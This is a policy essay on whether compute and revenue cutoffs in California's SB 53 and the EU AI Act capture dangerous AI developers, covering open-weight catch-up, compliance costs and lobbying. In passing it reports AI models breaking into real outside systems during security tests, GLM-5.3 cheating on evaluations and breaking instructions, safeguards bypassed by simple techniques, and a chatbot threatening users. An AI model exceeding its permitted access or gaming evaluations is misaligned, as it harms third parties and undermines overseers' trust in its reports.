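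**Foreign laboratories.** In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's latest model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, the US government's testing office, also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability that September.

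Z.ai announced the model in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A lower size cutoff in California would probably not have changed what happened next, because the state cannot easily inspect or fine a company in Beijing.

**Firms that modify another developer's model** can make it more capable, or remove its safeguards, for far less than it cost to train. GLM-5.3 shows how much this kind of work can achieve. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so another company with enough skill and computing power could have attempted the same improvements.

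Size cutoffs can miss makers of small specialised models. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. That implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 2% of the American cutoff. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing them. No size cutoff required this, and a less careful group could train a similar model on those viruses without reaching any cutoff. Even a much larger DNA model might not be covered, because both SB 53 and the EU's rules are for general-purpose models.

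### Eight developers against the cutoffs

SB 53's stricter duties depend on both revenue (above $500 million) and training compute (above 10^26 FLOP), while the EU's cutoff is 10^25 FLOP regardless of revenue. Training compute is usually estimated as six times parameters times tokens, but many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only these "active" parameters.

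The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 6.8 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-5, using the companies' own figures. All three models are below both cutoffs, but the companies have since released stronger ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. If, like Kimi K2, it uses 3.2% of them for each token, about 90 billion are active. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did with K2, would take 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU cutoff. Training it on 30 trillion would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cutoff. Both figures are far below 10^26.

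Large companies are not always easier to place above or below a cutoff. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to a listing for Amazon's Ergo that gives it 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Ergo would exceed the EU cutoff if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, but would need about 300 trillion to exceed California's.

Revenue is sometimes easier to compare with a cutoff. Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025, ten times California's $500 million cutoff. Z.ai reported revenue of only about $27 million for the first half of 2025 in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale.

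| Developer | California revenue test | California compute test | EU compute test | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In | In | In | Company statements on revenue; its published compliance framework for SB 53 |
| Meta | In | Unknown | In | Company accounts; technical report for Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) |
| Amazon | In | Unknown | Unknown | Company accounts; Raschka's link for Ergo |
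| Z.ai | Out | Unknown | Unknown | Prospectus; company figures for GLM-5 |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Technical report for Kimi K2; thezvi for K3 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Technical report for V3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Out, if it still sells nothing | Unknown | Unknown | The company's stated plan |
| Arc Institute | Out | Out | Out | Non-profit status; paper on Evo 2 |

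Only Anthropic clearly meets both California tests. For most of the other developers, the compute figure is missing or out of date. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand this figure. Otherwise, it will have to rely on developers to say whether they are covered.

The three Chinese laboratories probably train their models with fewer than 10^26 operations, judging by their earlier ones. If so, even SB 53's lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, do not apply to them. They are much closer to the EU cutoff, and the European Commission can bring a model below that cutoff under the rules. The EU's rules apply to models that a company offers in the EU, so Safe Superintelligence could stay outside them by not offering one there.

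### How quickly smaller developers catch up

Raschka compared open-weight and closed models on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind at hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

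Going by these two estimates, hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The model performed like one from the previous December overall and like one from February at hacking, so it lagged by about six months in general ability and four in hacking.

A better explanation is that the estimates cover different models on different dates. Epoch AI's figure is for GLM-5.3, while Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November. The lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days a month later.

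The estimated lag also depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven on a simulated attack on a company network, though it considered the second result weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to what it can do in practice.

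These estimates all count from the day a closed model became public, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American developers often hold a model back for months. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The public lag is three months, but officials who tested the first model in January had six months to prepare. This is a good reason to put the largest developers under early reporting rules, even though the same ability will soon be available elsewhere.

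The time between release and widespread use may be longer still, because the best open-weight models are too big for most computers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, a non-profit that promotes open models, lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index. However, users can also rent access. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, roughly half the price of one with the closed models in its comparison.

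Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which one such model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### The case for keeping a size cutoff

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect guide to risk and that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would help determine what precautions a developer must take. Compute works as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure.

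Using a size cutoff as a filter answers part of Newsom's objection, because a little extra paperwork for some harmless models is much less wasteful than a law that imposes every precaution on them. But the filter still misses dangerous models that fall below the cutoff. Heim and Koessler leave some of these models to other laws, which works only if those laws exist.

Their choice of what to count is also outdated. They recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after the main run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. On their measure, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have the same compute, although Z.ai says all the newer model's gains came after the main run. SB 53 and the EU's Act also count later training, which is now a better approach.

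In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. One advantage is that the rules could cover a company's security and its internal use of AI, not only its releases. A spending test would probably cover Safe Superintelligence if it spent its money quickly enough, but it would do little about the Arc Institute or a firm that cheaply modifies someone else's model.

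The best argument for concentrating on large developers is that they have usually reached new capabilities first. AISI has consistently found closed models to be the most capable at hacking, and two of the biggest jumps it has recorded came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. A rule for leading developers can give defenders this kind of head start, but it helps only if somebody fixes the flaws in that time.

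But the pattern may not hold for biology. A group with good data on viruses could build a dangerous specialised model without first matching the largest laboratories in any other area.

### What the 2026 incidents show

The known incidents also involve large developers. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also mentions that OpenAI breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

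These companies may have had more incidents because their models are more capable and get more freedom to act. But they also run more tests and have more staff to examine the results. Suppose a large developer runs 1,000 security tests and finds four break-ins. A small developer with the same rate that runs only 50 tests would find no break-ins about 82% of the time, so finding none would be almost no evidence that its model was safer.

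Uneven disclosure also biases the record of known cases. A small company with no reporting duty and few journalists watching it can probably keep an incident quiet more easily than a large one can. But large companies can keep quiet too, so the record may also undercount their incidents. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

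Outsiders do find problems when they test smaller developers' models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking instructions during its evaluations. Irregular could test the model partly because it was available, whereas outsiders can't run the same check on a small laboratory's closed, unreleased model. The incidents are therefore good evidence that large developers need supervision, but they give little reason to think small ones don't.

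### Comparing the remedies

A capability threshold would best address Newsom's objection, because it would apply to any model that could do enough damage. Officials can already test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after its release, and later found that Kimi K3 did better on a test of building cyberattacks (CAISI). But by then, anyone could have downloaded either model. To test a model before release, officials have to know about it, and a compute or spending cutoff is still the easiest way to find most such models.

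The White House's voluntary framework uses a hacking test but covers only closed models. This excludes GLM-5.3, which presents the very danger the framework was designed to address.

Regular updates would keep a compute cutoff useful for longer. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's cutoff. A regulator could keep lowering the cutoff, but the rules would then cover more small developers every year. Heim and Koessler point out that the cutoff might instead need to rise, if models at the current level prove fairly harmless. An agency with recent test results could decide whether to raise or lower the cutoff much better than a legislature that set one number years earlier.

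*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes starting with voluntary guidance for firms that modify models, and with duties on the original developer, such as limiting what others may change. It would regulate the modifying firms directly only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Many firms modify models, and most do so for harmless purposes, such as handling hospital paperwork.

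This order makes sense for closed models, whose developers can control what customers do, but it works badly for open-weight models because the original developer loses that control on release. That developer's most useful duty would be to test, before release, how dangerous the model becomes after someone removes its safeguards and trains it further.

Setting a compute cutoff for those who modify existing models is also difficult. SB 1047 would have covered a company that adapted a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm could use as much compute on post-training as Z.ai used on the whole main run for GLM-5 and still be below a quarter of that threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines instead treat a modifier as the developer of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. This threshold adjusts to the size of the model, but removing safeguards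 takes far less compute. A rule against knowingly distributing a model without its safeguards, once tests have found it dangerous, would address their removal more directly than any measure of size.

Biological models need their own compute cutoff. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general cutoff. Evo 2, trained with about 22 times that much compute, would have exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 has no separate cutoff for biological models. A cutoff that low would also cover academic models with no connection to disease, so regulators could limit it to models whose training data include viruses that infect people.

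## Whether size cutoffs would entrench the largest AI developers

Laws that cover only large AI developers spare small ones most of the cost of compliance, so on cost alone they help challengers. But oversight can also help the largest developers by reassuring their customers, giving them regular contact with officials and letting them shape the tests. A size cutoff doesn't remove these advantages, and in a voluntary programme it can reserve them for the largest firms, which need them least.

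| How oversight could protect large developers | If a law exempts small developers | If a voluntary programme excludes small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Weaker effect, because small developers do not pay | Weaker effect, for the same reason |
| Official approval that reassures customers | Stronger effect, if exempt developers cannot get approval | Stronger effect |
| Privileged contact with government | Slightly stronger effect, because officials deal mostly with the firms they regulate | Stronger effect |
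| Influence over the tests | Little change until lawmakers extend the tests to smaller developers | Stronger effect, because only members work with the testers |

### What compliance costs

In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules, estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules the EU was then considering for general-purpose models. It used public data, interviews with AI companies and testing organisations, and costs from other regulated industries. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside testing because the model would fail the first, and new documentation and quality controls.

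| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the smallest models to the largest, but the compliance cost less than doubles. This fixed-cost effect is the usual justification for exempting small firms.

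The estimate probably understates the burden on a small developer. About two-thirds of the €61 million investment is a year's salaries. The Future Society based that amount on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022 and used it for every size of model. A laboratory that paid only €5 million in salaries would have invested about €24 million, and compliance would cost about 3.4% of that.

These figures are for a draft, and estimates for the laws now in force are scarcer. The EU's code of practice gives no figure, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. That article cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, but this is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for screening job applicants. AEI, a free-market think tank, calls compliance estimates for AI rules notoriously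 unreliable. It asked chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, but not with SB 53.

If complying with SB 53 cost as much per model as The Future Society's highest estimate, a developer just above the $500 million revenue cutoff would spend roughly 0.3% of its revenue on compliance for each new model, or a little over 1% for four models a year. That expense is small beside the €2 billion that The Future Society estimated a model of that size would cost to build. The price of chips probably does far more than these laws to keep small companies out.

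### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date, for tasks such as selling advertising and measuring their audience. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

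Concentration can rise even when every vendor loses business. Suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and four others serve 10 each. If each vendor loses three websites, the largest vendor's share rises from 60% to 67%.

The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that most of the increase was among vendors that use personal data. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising vendors. The study is therefore good evidence that a costly rule can quickly concentrate a market, but weaker evidence that the concentration is permanent.

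The GDPR has few exemptions for small firms, so the study mostly shows what can happen without a size cutoff. A cutoff would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. They did so within a week, too soon for compliance costs to have driven many small vendors out of business. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* attributes the cuts to nervous publishers, who might still have dropped small vendors that were exempt from the law.

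Business customers could react to AI laws in the same way. A hospital might choose a developer with a published safety plan and an annual audit over an exempt developer that has neither, even though it could legally buy from either.

### Approval as a selling point

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes rules that would make official testing commercially valuable. CAISI, the government's testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough staff. The paper would also ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products built on them for sensitive work. Recognition became valuable to credit rating agencies in a similar way, once other rules required it.

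CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to meet its deadlines.

A missed deadline could still hurt a small developer, which would be free to release its model but might lack the evaluation that government customers needed. OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private assessors. If their evaluations counted, a developer could avoid the queue. Lawmakers could let any developer request an official evaluation, while requiring one only for the most capable models. Small developers could then get approval if they needed it and otherwise avoid the cost.

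### Access to officials and influence over tests

Some participants can have more influence than others even when a process is open to everyone. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the EU's code of practice, but *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found industry had privileged access to meetings with the European Commission and to dedicated workshops. The White House consulted far fewer companies on its testing framework, and only three large developers are known to have edited the draft.

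A mandatory law can create a milder version of this advantage. Officials who supervise five developers will learn mostly from those five and probably ask them first when they want to change a rule. An exempt developer saves money but has no regular contact in the agency.

Officials also need technical advice to design tests, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the dominant companies supplying it have a stake in the result. A large company might suggest tests that match what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that writing such a company's existing practices into law costs it little and forces its competitors to catch up.

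The EU code requires an outside evaluation of new models that pose systemic risk unless they are "similarly safe" to models that already comply. A developer with a compliant model can probably use this exemption more easily than a newcomer can, which may help entrench established developers. But Torchio and Goodgeri suggest that developers may seldom use the exemption, because they want customers to think each new model is different.

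### What founders fear and what OpenAI wants

Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a discussion that startup founders attended the day after OpenAI published its proposal. The American Innovators Network, a startup advocacy group, sponsored it. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of Creed, thought many people were using regulation to raise barriers to entry. Josh Schwartz of Phaselaw said it was almost impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that applied to it.

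Most of these complaints are not about laws for frontier developers. SB 53 does not apply to a startup that builds a product on another company's model, because the startup has not used 10^26 operations to train its own. Conflicting state privacy laws may well burden such a firm more.

Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI made a more relevant point, that startups should get new models before the public does. The White House framework gives "trusted partners" early access to powerful models, so a startup competing with one of these partners could fall weeks behind, regardless of its own compliance costs.

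The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes OpenAI's call for mandatory testing to both real safety concerns and business interests. It argues that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. The argument is more convincing for the Chinese models than for small American developers, because OpenAI's proposed requirement would cover only the most capable models, and few small developers have one.

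Defenders of these laws can reply that the largest developers bear most of the laws' cost and spend heavily to stop stricter ones. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that AI companies were lobbying partly to halt tougher regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the campaign was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support. Companies that expected strict rules to protect them would have little reason to lobby against those rules.

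But a company can oppose strict duties and still want a law that suits it. The single federal law that OpenAI wants would probably save money for every developer above the cutoffs, and it would leave the details to officials in Washington, where large companies have the most lobbyists.

### Research on AI companies' influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, such as deciding which risks officials discuss, as an important way industry influences American policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

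Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts played it down. One said that developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not succeeded commercially. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic now earns billions of dollars a year. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the billion-dollar cost of training runs, which still seems right for the largest models.

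Smaller developers also lobby. Two of the experts mentioned the French startup Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior government official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

More recent work is larger, but its evidence is not necessarily stronger. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of tactics associated with capture in 100 news articles and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The count shows which tactics journalists report, but an article about a private dinner or a new lobbyist seldom establishes that a law changed as a result.

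#### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Specialist AI developers still spend less on lobbying than older technology companies. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. These totals combine PYMNTS's figures for the first half with the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record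 sums on lobbying in the US*.

OpenAI's lobbying that quarter included antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help developers warn each other about attacks or dangerous behaviour in their models. It could also help the largest developers coordinate at the expense of smaller ones, so it would matter whether the sharing was open to all developers.

#### Campaign spending

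AI money went to both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta set up two groups of its own.

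After the vote, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of which side had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In the best-known contest, the groups spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

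AI companies' spending is divided, so it is hard to treat the industry as a single interest seeking the same kind of law. Anthropic could still be supporting regulation to burden its rivals, but its own proposals would exempt most small developers.

### Does any of this prove capture?

The spending figures meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. They show that companies are trying to influence policy. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they do not show that a decision changed. They do not even show which side a company took on a bill it listed. The interviews offer informed opinion about methods, and Wei and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the industry has already captured AI policy.

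The EU code comes closer to meeting the standard, because outsiders could compare its successive drafts. Technology companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict measures and repeatedly said they might not sign. The third draft contained significant concessions to developers on copyright, and the final version dropped protections for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodgeri found that the Commission had become less open about the process in the last months of drafting, which makes it hard to tell who obtained each change.

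But the final version also removed a two-tier list of risks that critics thought favoured companies, and it kept outside evaluations. Torchio and Goodgeri call it an acceptable compromise. The evidence therefore gives reason to suspect weak capture, since even a diluted code seems better than none. In California, legislators also weakened SB 53 in response to its opponents, but the record does not show who asked for which change.

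In both cases the known changes mostly reduced what large developers had to do. They may have made the rules less protective, but they did not make it harder for small developers to compete. So far there is much less evidence that incumbents will use heavy regulation to keep out newcomers than that they will weaken the rules for themselves.

### Crossing the line for the first time

A developer that outgrows an exemption can acquire several new duties at once. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer whose annual revenue passes $500 million takes on heavier duties the following January, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York will use the same revenue threshold from 2027, so a developer active in both states will pass both thresholds at the same time.

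A company approaching the cutoff should at least be able to anticipate the duties. One that earns $75 million a month passes $500 million in July, which leaves it more than five months to prepare. It is also unlikely to limit its sales to avoid the duties, the way some banks limit their assets, because its investors want fast growth and compliance costs little compared with losing sales.

Developers get less warning of the EU's cutoff because it depends on a training run. The law firm Steptoe says a developer should estimate the compute before a large run and notify the Commission if it expects to reach the threshold, sometimes before training is complete. Developers are more likely to bunch just below this threshold than below $500 million of revenue. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could cut it by a quarter to stay under the threshold, perhaps with little loss of quality.

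Established developers had an easier start in Europe than later ones will have. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies already above the threshold could use that year to learn what officials expected. A developer that crosses it in 2027 will face enforcement immediately. Giving every developer a transition period when it first crosses the threshold would remove this advantage.

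However, long transition periods are dangerous when firms grow quickly, as the delays in testing Silicon Valley Bank showed. AI developers move faster than banks. A developer that releases a model every four months would release three during a one-year transition.

Lawmakers could instead delay only some duties. Incident reports, protection against theft and tests before release should apply immediately, because a stolen or openly published model cannot be recalled. Outside audits and formal quality systems could wait a year. The Future Society puts the cost of documentation and quality systems at about €360,000, a quarter of the compliance bill for a model trained with 10^26 operations. A company with $500 million of revenue can afford that, but it may need time to hire safety staff and find a qualified auditor.

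The tiers in the federal FRONTIER Act would stagger some duties by developer size. Judged by revenue alone, a developer that tripled its sales every year would take a little over four years to grow from the $50 million threshold to the $5 billion one.
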